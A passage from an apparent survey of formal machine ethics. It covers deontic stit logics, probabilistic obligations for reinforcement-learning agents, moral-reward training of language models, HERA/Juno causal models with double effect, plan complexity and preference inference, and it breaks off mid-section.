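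Cignarale's logic averages over the situations an agent cannot tell apart, weighting each equally. It therefore cannot represent a rescuer who hears tapping and becomes 95% sure that the miners are in shaft A. Blocking A would then save 9.5 miners on average, so the obligation should change.

### Obligations based on belief

The agent's probabilities may also be wrong. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds a belief-based obligation to the objective and subjective kinds. Under this obligation, an agent ought to ensure a result if every action that maximises expected utility, according to its own beliefs, would ensure it.

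In their example, an anaesthetic kills patients who have recently eaten. A patient has just had a meal, but the chart wrongly records an empty stomach. The anaesthetist gives the drug and the patient dies. Giving the drug has a value of 1 if the stomach is empty and −1 if it is not, and withholding it has a value of 0. The anaesthetist assigns a probability of 0.9 to the stomach being empty, so giving the drug has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

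| Obligation | What it depends on | What the anaesthetist ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The patient has eaten | Withhold the drug |
| Subjective | Either situation is possible | No obligation either way |
| Belief-based | An empty stomach is much more likely | Give the drug |

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take the belief-based obligation as a good reason to excuse her, but the excuse depends on the values. If death had a value of −10, giving the drug would be worth −0.1 and she ought to withhold it. The definition also allows any probabilities the agent has, so a doctor who never read the chart and assumed that the patient had not eaten would have the same obligation.

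Belief-based and subjective obligations can conflict, and the conflict shows a problem with the formula. Suppose that on an empty stomach, giving the drug is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1, while both are worth 0 if the patient has eaten. Giving it is at least as good in either case. But the formula uses probabilities conditional on everything the doctor knows, including her own choice. If she thinks the stomach is empty in 10% of the cases where she gives the drug and 90% of the cases where she withholds it, giving it scores 0.2 and withholding it scores 0.9. She therefore ought to withhold it, although her choice cannot change what the patient has eaten. A designer can prevent this by requiring that the agent's beliefs about the past do not depend on its upcoming choice.

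The logic has a complete set of axioms and a mechanical decision procedure. Under these axioms, agents always know their belief-based obligations and can knowingly meet them. The completeness proof uses models with a separate value function for each kind of obligation, so the axioms do not require all three kinds to follow from the same measure of welfare. How an agent's obligations should change when it learns something new is an open problem.

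### Expected act utilitarian logic

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a logic called expected act utilitarianism, which they first presented in 2022. It keeps Horty's tree of histories and adds a probability to each step. The quality of an action *K* at moment *m* is

$$Q(K) = \sum_{m'} \Pr(m' \mid m)\, \max_{K'} Q(K'),$$

where *m*′ ranges over the moments that *K* can lead to and *K*′ over the actions available there. An action is optimal if no other action has a higher quality, and obligations follow from the optimal actions as in Horty's logic.

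This logic fits the Markov decision processes used in reinforcement learning. A designer can unroll such a process into a tree in which each visit to a state is a moment and each complete run is a history. The value of a history is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The same actions are then optimal in the tree and in the process. The designer has to treat other agents as part of the environment and estimate how likely they are to take each action, which Horty's method did not require.

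An obligation can also concern the probability of an outcome. In the earlier motorway test, the car had no obligation to avoid collisions because none of its actions could guarantee safety. But an action may guarantee that the chance of a collision stays below 1%, so the car can have an obligation to keep it below that level.

In the paper's worked example, an agent chooses between *K*1 and *K*2. *K*1 leads to a second choice between a certain 7 and a gamble with an expected value of 6.8. The agent would take the 7, so *K*1 is worth 7. *K*2 has an expected value of 7.5, so it is optimal. Since a fact *B* holds in every history that *K*2 allows, the agent ought to ensure *B*.

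### Strategic obligations

Now suppose the certain 7 rises to 10, which makes *K*1 optimal. Another fact, *A*, holds only in the history worth 10. The agent still has no ordinary obligation to ensure *A*, because it could take the gamble after choosing *K*1. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore define a strategic obligation, which depends on the agent's policy, its choice of action at every moment. An agent has a strategic obligation to ensure *A* if every optimal policy guarantees *A*. The optimal policy here is to choose *K*1 and then take the 10, so the agent has a strategic obligation to ensure *A*.

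The same idea helps with the sick relative from the previous section, where a visit tomorrow was worth 10, a visit today 8 and no visit 0. The optimal policy is to stay at home today and go tomorrow, so the agent has a strategic obligation to visit. But if the probability that it will go tomorrow is *q*, staying at home is worth 10*q*, and it should go today unless *q* is above 0.8. The ordinary obligation doesn't account for this risk either, because *Q* also assumes that the agent will make the best choices later. That assumption is reasonable for software that reliably follows an optimal policy. If people may interrupt the agent, or if its training has produced only a roughly optimal policy, the designer should include the chance of failure in the model.

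### A drone that should avoid a playground

In their 2024 experiments, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas simulated a drone carrying a heart for transplant across a city in high winds. The drone can move in four directions. Each move has a 70% chance of succeeding, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in one of the other directions. The drone earns a reward of 10 for reaching the hospital and a penalty of 1 for every other space. The designers also want the drone to have at least a 75% chance of avoiding a playground, which makes its route almost twice as long even in the best case.

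The researchers started from the policy with the highest expected reward and changed it in small steps. At each step, they calculated which changes would most increase the reward and which would most increase the chance of avoiding the playground.

| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | Near 0 | 142 |
| Follow the average of the two directions | Near 100% | Just under 110 |
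| Improve safety when below 75%, otherwise improve reward | About 75% | Almost 120 |

The alternating method therefore reduced the mission reward by about 22 points, or 15%. Its chance of avoiding the playground kept crossing 75% in both directions, so a designer would need to check the final policy before using it. The researchers also tried blending the safest policy with the highest-reward one, but no blend that met the threshold did better than the safest policy itself.

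In a further test, the drone may cross the playground if it visits a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. The formula requires the chance of visiting the checkpoint to exceed 90% if the chance of crossing is at least 75%. This is much weaker than the intended rule, because a drone that crosses on 74% of its flights complies without ever visiting the checkpoint. To match the original obligation, the 75% threshold should be lowered to just above 25%.

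The researchers also tested agents that had to discover their rewards by exploring. In 24 random grid worlds, agents had to avoid tempting coins with a probability above 75%, and a filter called a shield blocked forbidden actions during training. Agents that learned only from rewards came to rely on the shield. Without it, their average chance of avoiding the coins would have been below 20%. The alternating method raised this average towards 75%, but it levelled off below that, so removing the shield after training would still have been risky.

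A separate program checks which strategic obligations a reward function creates by finding an optimal policy and testing whether it satisfies the formula. On a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions, the program took about 20 to 25 seconds per obligation. When several policies are optimal, however, it tests only one. If two routes are equally good and only one passes a school, the program may report an obligation to pass the school, although the definition gives no such obligation.

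### Improving a policy under a constraint

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet a probabilistic obligation. The algorithm starts with a compliant policy and goes through the states one at a time. In each state, it lists the actions that pass a compliance test and switches to the best of them if this increases the expected reward. It stops when no such switch helps.

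According to a theorem in the paper, the algorithm ends with a compliant policy that is locally optimal, meaning that no compliant change in a single state would improve it. The argument is that every switch improves the policy, so the algorithm never returns to an earlier one, and because there are finitely many policies, it must eventually stop. A better policy may still exist if reaching it requires changes in several states at once.

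The proof also assumes that every switch preserves compliance, which the printed test does not ensure. The test checks the chance of success from the state where the agent switches actions, but the obligation concerns the chance from the start. Suppose a robot must have at least a 40% chance of reaching a ward, and its first corridor leads to a dead end half the time. If it gets through, a safe route always reaches the ward, and a shortcut with a higher reward reaches it half the time. The shortcut passes the test at 50%, but taking it lowers the chance from the start to 25%, below the required 40%. The designer can repair the algorithm by recalculating the chance from the start before each switch.

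Makarova and Abbas compared the algorithm's results with the best policies, found by trying every possibility. In a model with four states, the algorithm found the best policy, worth 71.05. In a six-state grid, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although a compliant policy worth 78.71 existed. Occasional random switches helped it escape from such policies, but too many prevented it from settling. With a second obligation on the same grid, the best setting found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs.

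### Whether the added obligation is utilitarian

In expected act utilitarian logic, an agent's obligations follow from its optimal policy. The drone's highest-reward policy almost always crosses the playground, so its mission reward doesn't oblige it to avoid the playground. The designer adds that obligation separately, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe such obligations as non-negotiable.

Makarova and Abbas try to preserve the link with utility by assuming a second, hidden reward. An agent meets its obligation by maximising the hidden reward, and then chooses the policy with the highest mission reward among those that do so. They acknowledge that this may be circular. If rewards for single steps cannot express the obligation, the designer has to assign values to the histories directly, guided only by the obligation, so utility no longer explains why the agent has it.

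A probability threshold makes the problem worse. Suppose policy X avoids the playground 95% of the time and policy Y avoids it 55% of the time. A drone that tosses a coin before take-off to choose between them avoids it 75% of the time, which meets the threshold. If every compliant policy maximised the hidden reward, X and the coin toss would have the same expected value. But the coin toss's value is the average of X's and Y's, so Y would have that value too and would also be optimal, even though it violates the obligation. Therefore, if the drone may toss such a coin, no assignment of values to histories can make exactly the compliant policies optimal.

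A utilitarian might still accept the constraint as a correction, because the drone's reward covers only delivery and operating costs. Suppose crossing the playground reduces the children's welfare by *c* units on average, on the same scale as the reward. The highest-reward policy then has a total of about 142 − *c*, the 75% policy about 120 − 0.25*c*, and the policy that nearly always avoids the playground about 110. The 75% policy is best only if *c* is between about 29 and 40. If *c* is lower, the drone should cross, and if *c* is higher, it should almost always avoid the playground. A utilitarian designer would include *c* in the value function and let the drone work out how much risk to accept.

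If the value function already includes everyone's welfare, a constraint that changes the agent's choice can only lower the expected total, so an act utilitarian would reject it. A rule utilitarian might accept it if designers often misjudge *c* and a simple rule would prevent more harm than it caused. That defence needs evidence of designers' mistakes, which the logic does not provide. *NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) takes the opposite approach and lets a sum over all agents override short-term obligations, but it sums a measure of uncertainty rather than welfare.

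### Training language models on total payoff

A designer can also use total welfare as the training reward, with no separate obligation. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model, this way. The model played a repeated version of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. The prompt showed the payoffs and previous moves but called the actions "action1" and "action2" so that the model would not simply recall what it had read about the game.

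The researchers trained separate copies of the model on four rewards, for 1,000 rounds of updates each, and repeated the training five times. The main opponent played tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

| Reward | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defects |
| Total payoff (utilitarian) | Cooperates |
| Penalty of 3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated (rule-based) | Almost never breaks the rule, and usually cooperates |
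| Own payoff with the same penalty | Cooperates and defects about equally often, but avoids breaking the rule |

The selfish model did not learn to maximise its long-term payoff. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 3 per round, while steady defection earns only 1 after the first round. When Tennant and colleagues switched a selfish model to a utilitarian or rule-based reward halfway through training, it partly unlearned its strategy. In later tests, it played much like the models trained on the moral reward from the start.

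The utilitarian reward did not reliably teach the model to maximise total payoff. In the training game, cooperating lowers the model's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. Cooperation therefore raises the total by 2, and a model that learns "always cooperate" receives the same reward as one that learns "maximise the total". Tennant and colleagues tested the models on four other games, with the actions renamed. The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, even in a game where the players sometimes had to defect to achieve the highest total. The rule-based model was trained not to defect against a cooperator, and the utilitarian model followed that rule equally well, since a player that always cooperates never breaks it.

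The rule-based reward is easier to use outside such games because it requires only a memory of the other player's last move, whereas the utilitarian reward requires everyone's payoffs or reliable estimates of them. *MoralReason* (2025) criticises the experiment because the test games are so similar to the training game that success in them is weak evidence of a general moral principle.

Training each agent on its own payoff risks teaching it to exploit others. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning had this effect on initially cooperative language models. Their method, which accounts for how the other player learns, produced higher total payoffs and agents that resisted exploitation.

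Moral rewards can also have side effects in larger models. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) found that these rewards made a 27-billion-parameter model more resistant to prompts assigning it an unethical persona, but reduced its accuracy on a test of moral judgement from 78% to 66.5%.

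## Judging actions and plans by what they cause

A utilitarian agent compares plans by the total value of their consequences, so it ignores whether a harm is a side effect of a plan or the means by which the plan works. Many people think this difference matters, and some principles that researchers have programmed into machines depend on it. To apply such a principle, an agent needs a model of which events cause which. A utilitarian agent also needs such a model to predict the consequences it adds up.

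### Causal models in HERA and Juno

HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) is a software library that evaluates actions by several ethical principles. Its models combine Horty's account of agency with Judea Pearl's causal graphs, a combination Bentzen outlined in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016). *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes the library and a robot that uses it to explain its judgements. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presents Juno, a later reimplementation of HERA.

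A model for these systems has six main parts:

- actions, exactly one of which the agent performs in each option;
- background facts, such as a fire, which the agent's choice does not affect;
- consequences, each of which is either true or false;
- mechanisms, one rule for each consequence, which give the conditions under which it is true;
- utilities, which assign numbers to actions and consequences;
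- intentions, which list the consequences each action aims at.

For example, the mechanism *people_can_see* := *lights_on* ∨ *daylight* makes *people_can_see* true when the lights are on or it is day. Mechanisms may not form loops, so once the agent's action and the background facts are fixed, the program can work out every consequence in turn.

HERA uses a but-for test to decide what causes what. An event *y* causes a consequence *c* in option *w* if both are true and *c* would have been false without *y*:

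$$y \leadsto c \iff w \models y \wedge c \ \text{ and } \ w_{\neg y} \models \neg c.$$

To find *w*<sub>¬*y*</sub>, the program sets *y* to false, ignores the mechanism that would normally determine *y*, and recalculates everything that depends on it. (Read literally, the 2017 definition leaves all other facts unchanged, so nothing could cause anything else. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) print the corrected version in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*.)

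### The utilitarian principle and double effect

HERA's utilitarian principle permits an option if no alternative has a higher total utility. The total counts the utility of everything that is true in an option, whatever caused it, so the principle does not use the but-for test.

The principle of double effect comes from Catholic theology. Under HERA's version, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

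1. The action is not bad in itself, so its utility is at least 0.
2. No intended consequence is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence causes a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

Lindner and colleagues test both principles on three cases. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the boat case, an overloaded boat will sink with everyone on board unless the crew throws the largest of four people into the sea. In the lying case, a care robot tells Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes the robot, exercises and becomes healthy.

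| Case | Total if the agent acts | Total if it does not | Double effect on acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | 4 | −4 | Permitted |
| Throw the man overboard | 2 | −4 | Permitted |
| Lie to Mr Smith | 4 | −5 | Forbidden |

The utilitarian principle requires the agent to act in all three cases. Double effect forbids the lie because Mr Smith's false belief (−1) causes his health (+5). In the trolley problem, by contrast, the one person's death does not save the five, who would survive even if he escaped.

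The boat result is surprising because throwing someone overboard looks like using him as a means. Lindner and colleagues explain that the throw is not a but-for cause of the man's death, since he would otherwise drown with the others. But their verdict does not depend on this. In the model, the others survive because the man leaves the boat, and his death is a separate effect. If he could have swum ashore after the boat sank, the throw would cause his death but still meet all five conditions. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, in which a harm is so closely tied to the means that it seems wrong to treat it as a side effect. To get the expected verdict, the designer would have to assign negative utility to being thrown into the sea.

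What double effect permits also depends on where the designer sets zero on the utility scale. Lindner and colleagues count each death as −1 and each survival as +1. If the designer counted only deaths, diverting the trolley would score −1 and doing nothing −5. A utilitarian agent would still divert the trolley, but double effect would forbid this because no consequence would have positive utility.

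HERA and Juno can also apply a version of Kant's rule against using people merely as means. If an action achieves its goal by affecting someone, that person must benefit from the goal. In one of Juno's test cases, a smart home can switch on a games console to keep noisy children quiet while a parent watches television or wraps presents. The utilitarian version switches it on in both cases, but the Kantian version does so only when the parent is wrapping presents because, in the model, the children benefit from the presents.

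The Kantian rule can only forbid actions, so it gives no reason to prefer one permitted action over another. On a quiet evening, it would allow the house either to turn on the lights or to evacuate everyone. Dennis and colleagues therefore use the utilitarian calculation to choose among the permitted actions. In Sileno and Zurek's architecture, norms likewise limit the options and values rank them.

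### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, describe a smart home that applied double effect and refused to save its residents from a fire. They use the case to argue that stakeholders' approval of a model is not enough. The house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. It is night, and the model has these mechanisms:

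- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is day.
- People leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or there is no danger in the house.

The printed model omits a mechanism for the danger, but Dennis (2023) supplies it in her slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, where a fire puts the house in danger. Having the lights on has a utility of −1 because they use electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The model's definition allows only one action per option, so the designer has to treat "lights and evacuation" as a single action.

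Doing nothing scores 0, and so does attempting an evacuation in the dark, because nobody can find the way out. Turning on the lights alone scores −1. Doing both scores 10 − 1 = 9, so a utilitarian house turns on the lights and evacuates. Double effect forbids this:

| Condition | Lights and evacuation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The action is not bad in itself | The actions have no stated utility, so they count as 0 | Met |
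| No intended consequence is bad | The model lists the lights being on as intended, at −1 | Not met |
| Some intended consequence is good | The other intended consequence, people leaving, has no stated utility | Not met |
| No bad consequence causes a good one | Without the lights, people could not see, leave or be safe | Not met |
| The total is positive | 9 | Met |

Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure only to the lights being a bad means to a good end. But the model as printed also violates both conditions on intentions. It would forbid an evacuation even at noon, when nobody needs the lights, because safety is not on the list of intended consequences.

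Dennis and Fisher are moving towards a fix that treats electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights then have a utility of 0 and electricity use has a utility of −1. Electricity use causes nothing else in the model, so it is no longer a means to the evacuation. The total utility is still 9.

This repair is not enough for the printed model, which still has no good intended consequence. The designer must also list safety as an intention. Dennis and Fisher's text requires every intended consequence to have a utility of at least 0, but their formula requires more than 0. Even then, the house could not evacuate under the formula, because it intends the lights to be on and that now has a utility of exactly 0.

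Juno's original model from 2021 avoids these problems. It already assigns the cost to electricity, and it counts a goal as intended if the action causes it and it is on a list of system goals, which includes safety but not the lights. In the slides, however, people leaving the house has a utility of −1, which makes leaving a bad means to safety and blocks the evacuation again. The 2021 case study handles this by setting the cost of leaving to 0 when there is a fire.

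The repair changes the verdict by moving a cost to another place in the diagram, although the house does the same things with the same results. This is a problem because a designer could excuse the care robot's lie in the same way, by making the false belief neutral and adding "Mr Smith has been deceived" as a further consequence worth −1. The new position of the cost is also debatable, because lights need electricity to work. If the mechanisms put the use of electricity before the light, that use becomes a means again.

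A better repair would limit the rule about means to serious harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the principle as applying to certain morally grave acts, such as causing a person's death. A threshold for seriousness would let the house use electricity to save lives, wherever the electricity use appears in the diagram. The designer would still have to choose the threshold, and people could disagree about whether a lie like the care robot's exceeds it.

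### From actions to plans

An agent usually has to judge a series of actions. A utilitarian agent that judged each action separately could never accept a loss now for a larger gain later. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore applies ethical principles to whole plans. Its planning language resembles STRIPS but also includes events that happen at fixed times, such as a trolley moving forward. A plan's utility is the sum of the utilities of all the facts that are true when it ends.

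The table shows how two plans are judged under six principles. In one, the agent diverts the trolley with a lever. In the other, the agent pushes a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley, and the model includes the assumption that pushing him is bad in itself.

| Principle | When a plan is permissible | Lever | Push | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | None of its actions is bad in itself | Yes | No | Polynomial time |
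| Utilitarian | No reachable state is better than its final state | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Leaving out actions would not prevent any harm present at the end | No | No | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | No other plan would prevent any harm present at the end | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
| No instrumental harm | No harm present at the end is a means to the goal | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
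| Double effect | It meets the five conditions as a whole | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |

The Asimovian principle also forbids doing nothing in both cases, so it leaves the agent without a permissible plan.

Checking the deontological principle is easy because the program only has to look up the utility of each action. The tests for harm are harder because several actions can contribute to the same result. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Removing either action alone makes no difference, so the program has to remove both to detect that light is a means to the goal. But removing all the actions at once can also miss an effect. If a plan presses a light switch twice, removing both presses leaves the light as it was, while removing one changes it. The program may therefore have to test every subset of the actions, and a plan with 20 actions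 has over a million subsets.

The utilitarian test is harder still because the program must compare the plan with everything else the agent could bring about. The test is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Lindner and colleagues prove this by building an arbitrary planning problem into the test. They add two facts worth 1 each and set all other utilities to 0. The agent can make the first fact true at any time, but the second only after it has solved the planning problem. A plan that achieves just the first fact is optimal exactly when the planning problem has no solution. Checking that a plan is optimal is therefore at least as hard as finding out whether a planning problem has a solution.

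Two of the definitions give doubtful results. The first counts only the final state, so a robot that hurts a patient for an hour and then heals her ends with the same utility as one that never hurt her. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a permanent fact that records the harm. A utilitarian agent would need a separate fact for each amount of suffering, since a single fact would make a minute of pain count as much as an hour.

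Second, double effect requires the final state to have a positive total, even if the agent did not cause the bad facts in it. Suppose 20 people are in danger and a rescuer can save only five. If each survivor counts as +1 and each death as −1, the rescue ends at −10, so double effect forbids it, even though doing nothing would end at −20. The designer could avoid this by requiring the plan to improve on doing nothing.

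### Searching for the best plan

Checking a plan does not tell the agent where to find a better one. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, give an algorithm that searches for a plan meeting the utilitarian principle:

1. List every possible state of the world and sort the states by utility, with the best first. Where states tie, put those that achieve the agent's original goal first.
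2. Ask an ordinary planning program whether the agent can reach the first state on the list.
3. If it cannot, remove that state and try the next.
4. If it can, and the state achieves the original goal, make this state the new goal. Any plan that reaches it is permissible.
5. If it can, but the state does not achieve the original goal, report that no permissible plan exists.

Each of the eight states in their trolley model specifies whether the five will die, whether the one will die, and whether the agent has made its decision. The original goal is only to have made a decision. Everyone survives in the best two states, worth 6 each, but the planner finds that neither can be reached. In the third, worth 4, the five survive, the one dies and the decision has been made. The agent can reach this state by pulling the lever.

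The last step of the algorithm follows from the demands of maximising utilitarianism. Suppose a robot's task is to make coffee, but it could do slightly more good by helping a neighbour and has no time for both. Every plan for making coffee is then impermissible. The algorithm reports this but does not return the plan for helping the neighbour, because that plan does not achieve the original goal.

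The list also grows very quickly with the number of facts. Thirty true-or-false facts give more than a billion states, and each call to the planner can be a hard problem. An agent with many facts would need a method that searches directly for good reachable states instead of listing impossible ones first.

### Tracking causes through a sequence of events

The but-for test fails when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Lindner and Bentzen give the example of someone who shoots a person already dying of poison. The victim would have died anyway, so the shot is not a but-for cause of the death. The boat case has the same structure.

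Other researchers use answer set programming to reason about causes. The programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver finds every set of conclusions that fits them. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) used this method to represent events over time and reason about an agent's responsibility, and tested it on the trolley problem and double effect. A later version of their system also covers rule utilitarianism. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel object that the 2015 program identifies causes from the form of its rules, without checking what would have happened otherwise.

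Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, continue this line of work with a more precise definition of cause. They criticise the common shortcut of making death a direct effect of pulling the lever, which represents diverting a trolley in the same way as shooting someone. They also criticise comparing the world before and after the action and attributing every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley arrives, this method blames the bystander who pulled the lever for the death. In their approach, pulling the lever only changes the trolley's route, and the program traces the events that follow.

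Sarmiento and colleagues' program uses the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed. Under this test, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. They illustrate it with two factories, one making speakers and the other life-saving medicines, that discharge wastewater into a lake. Either discharge alone is enough to leave a village without drinking water.

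| What happens | But-for causes | Causes under the NESS test |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker factory starts first, the medicine factory hours later | None | Speaker factory |
| Both factories start at the same time | None | Both factories |

The order of events matters because the medicine factory cannot cause a loss that has already happened. A model that lists only the final facts would omit this order. Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their program finds exactly the causes that meet their definition. They assume that time moves in steps and that the outcome of every event is certain, so the program cannot handle a discharge that only raises the chance of illness.

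A utilitarian agent does not need the NESS test to compare its own options, since it only has to know how the total changes. But this can lead several agents to a poor result. Suppose losing the water costs 10, the speakers are worth 3 and the medicines 6. The totals are:

| | Medicine factory runs | Medicine factory stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker factory runs | −1 | −7 |
| Speaker factory stops | −4 | 0 |

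If each factory expects the other to run, each does best by running too, because the water is lost either way. Total welfare is then −1, although it would have been 0 if neither had run. A rule against being a NESS cause of serious harm would stop both factories, but would let the medicine factory start if the water was already lost. However, if the speaker factory ignored the rule and both had to decide at the same time, the medicine factory would not run, and total welfare would fall from −1 to −7. Identifying causes helps assign responsibility, but a rule based on causes can still reduce welfare.

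### The cost of computing consequences

The calculation is easy when there are only a few options. HERA works through the mechanisms once for each option and adds up the utilities. Dennis and colleagues show that the time Juno needs to construct its models grows only polynomially with the number of actions and consequences. Sequences of actions are harder to evaluate because there can be so many of them. An agent with 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps has 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences, which would take a computer more than 3,000 years to check at a billion per second.

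*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) extends this analysis to problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Most are hard to compute, for reasons that include the number of combinations, uncertainty and other agents' strategies. In the planning results, checking a plan against deontology is quick only because someone has already decided which actions are bad. If the agent had to work out whether an action broke a general rule against deception, it would have to predict what people would come to believe.

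These worst-case results show that no known method can guarantee finding the best plan quickly in every case, although planning programs avoid examining most sequences by discarding unpromising ones early. A designer can reduce the computation by accepting any plan that reaches a set total utility. To check that a plan reaches a total of at least 50, the program only has to simulate it and add up the final utilities, which takes polynomial time. Finding such a plan can still be hard, but the agent does not have to prove that nothing better exists. Satisficing therefore has a practical advantage over maximising, whatever its merits as a moral theory.

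### Who supplies the causal model

All these methods start from a causal model written by a person. Nallur objects that an agent using HERA cannot revise its causal graph when it meets new information or a new environment. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel acknowledge the problem and partly address it by having the agent consider several models and assign a probability to each.

In their example, a robot does not know whether people value cakes or deaths. It starts with four equally likely models, in which baking a cake and killing three people can each be good or bad. It assumes that people praise good things 80% of the time and bad things 20% of the time, and that they condemn bad things 80% of the time and good things 20% of the time. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, it puts the probability that the utilitarian principle permits baking at 80%, and the probability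 that the principle permits killing at 20%.

The robot has learned about values, but the mechanisms are the same in all four models. The method also measures how likely an action is to be permissible, but not how bad a mistake would be. An action with a 90% chance of being slightly better than the alternative and a 10% chance of being a disaster would look safe.

When Juno detects a different situation, such as night or a fire, it can change the utilities, goals and background facts, but not the mechanisms. If the fire cuts off the power, the house will still calculate that turning on the lights lets people see, and will order an evacuation in the dark. The designer can prevent this by adding the power supply to the model, but must first anticipate the problem.

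HERA's original models also don't record whom the consequences affect. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel list this as a limitation, because a principle may need to depend on whether someone who is harmed also gets something in return. The later Kantian models record who benefits and who suffers, but not by how much. In the smart home, "people are safe" is worth 10 whether one person lives there or six.

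## Defining whose welfare counts and how it is measured

All the frameworks so far assume that someone has already decided who is affected and by how much. Jeremy's user enters the people affected and their pleasures, and Harsanyi's theorem starts from a fixed group whose members already have utility functions. A designer who writes "maximise total welfare" must still list the beings whose welfare counts and say how to measure it. The agent's choices may also change who is on the list, for example when it allocates money for fertility treatment.

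### Deriving preferences from physics

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) tries to identify beings and derive their utilities from a description of the physical world. He objects that earlier formalisations place agents outside the world, although brains obey the same laws as everything else. He works with cellular automata, model worlds made of cells that change state by a fixed rule. In the best-known one, Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is on or off, and nothing marks a group of squares as an agent.

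The rule maps each state of the whole world to the next, and each cell has finitely many possible values. A structure is the pattern on any finite set of cells at one time step. It can be as simple as a single cell or as complicated as a brain. A utility function *u* assigns a number to each complete history *h*.

To find out what a structure wants, Oesterheld imagines that an approximately rational being chose it in order to maximise some *u*. He then uses Bayes' theorem to work out how probable each *u* is:

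$$P(u \mid str@i) = \frac{P(str@i \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(str@i)}.$$

Here *str*@*i* means that the structure exists at time step *i*. The prior *P*(*u*) is the plausibility of the goal before anyone looks at the structure. The likelihood *P*(*str*@*i* | *u*) is the probability that a being with that goal would choose this structure. Oesterheld describes the method as reversing the "intentional stance" of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who explains a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

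The structure's welfare is the average utility of the history, weighted by these probabilities:

$$U_{str@i} = \sum_u P(u \mid str@i)\,u(h).$$

The agent then maximises the total over all time steps and all structures:

$$\sum_i \sum_{str@i} U_{str@i}.$$

A small example has only three possible utility functions. One is constant, so a being with that function does not care what happens. The other two represent goals, and the actual history fulfils only the first of those goals.

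| Utility function | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Utility of the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0 |
| First goal | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Second goal | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.14 | 0 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.175, gives the posteriors. The structure's welfare is about 0.57. It would have been 0.14 if the history had fulfilled only the second goal.

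### Priors and rationality

These numbers depend heavily on the priors. If the first goal had a prior of 0.05 and the constant function 0.7, the first goal's posterior would fall to 0.17, and so would the structure's welfare. Oesterheld suggests Ray Solomonoff's prior, which favours utility functions with short descriptions in some programming language. This gives lower probability to goals made to fit one structure, but the length of a description depends on the language.

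The likelihood requires a theory of rational choice, and philosophers disagree about whether agents should consider only what their actions cause or also what they are evidence for. The answer can change the decision, as in the earlier example of the doctor whose choice was evidence about what her patient had eaten. Oesterheld accepts that his formula needs a solution to this problem.

People are also irrational in systematic ways. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable account of how the person plans. Someone who always takes the apple may like apples and choose well, or hate apples and choose as badly as possible. A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second explanation, which is about as simple as the first. Oesterheld's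 method rules it out by assuming that people are approximately rational. This assumption is reasonable, but it would lead an agent to infer that a smoker who keeps failing to quit wants to smoke.

### Every structure counts

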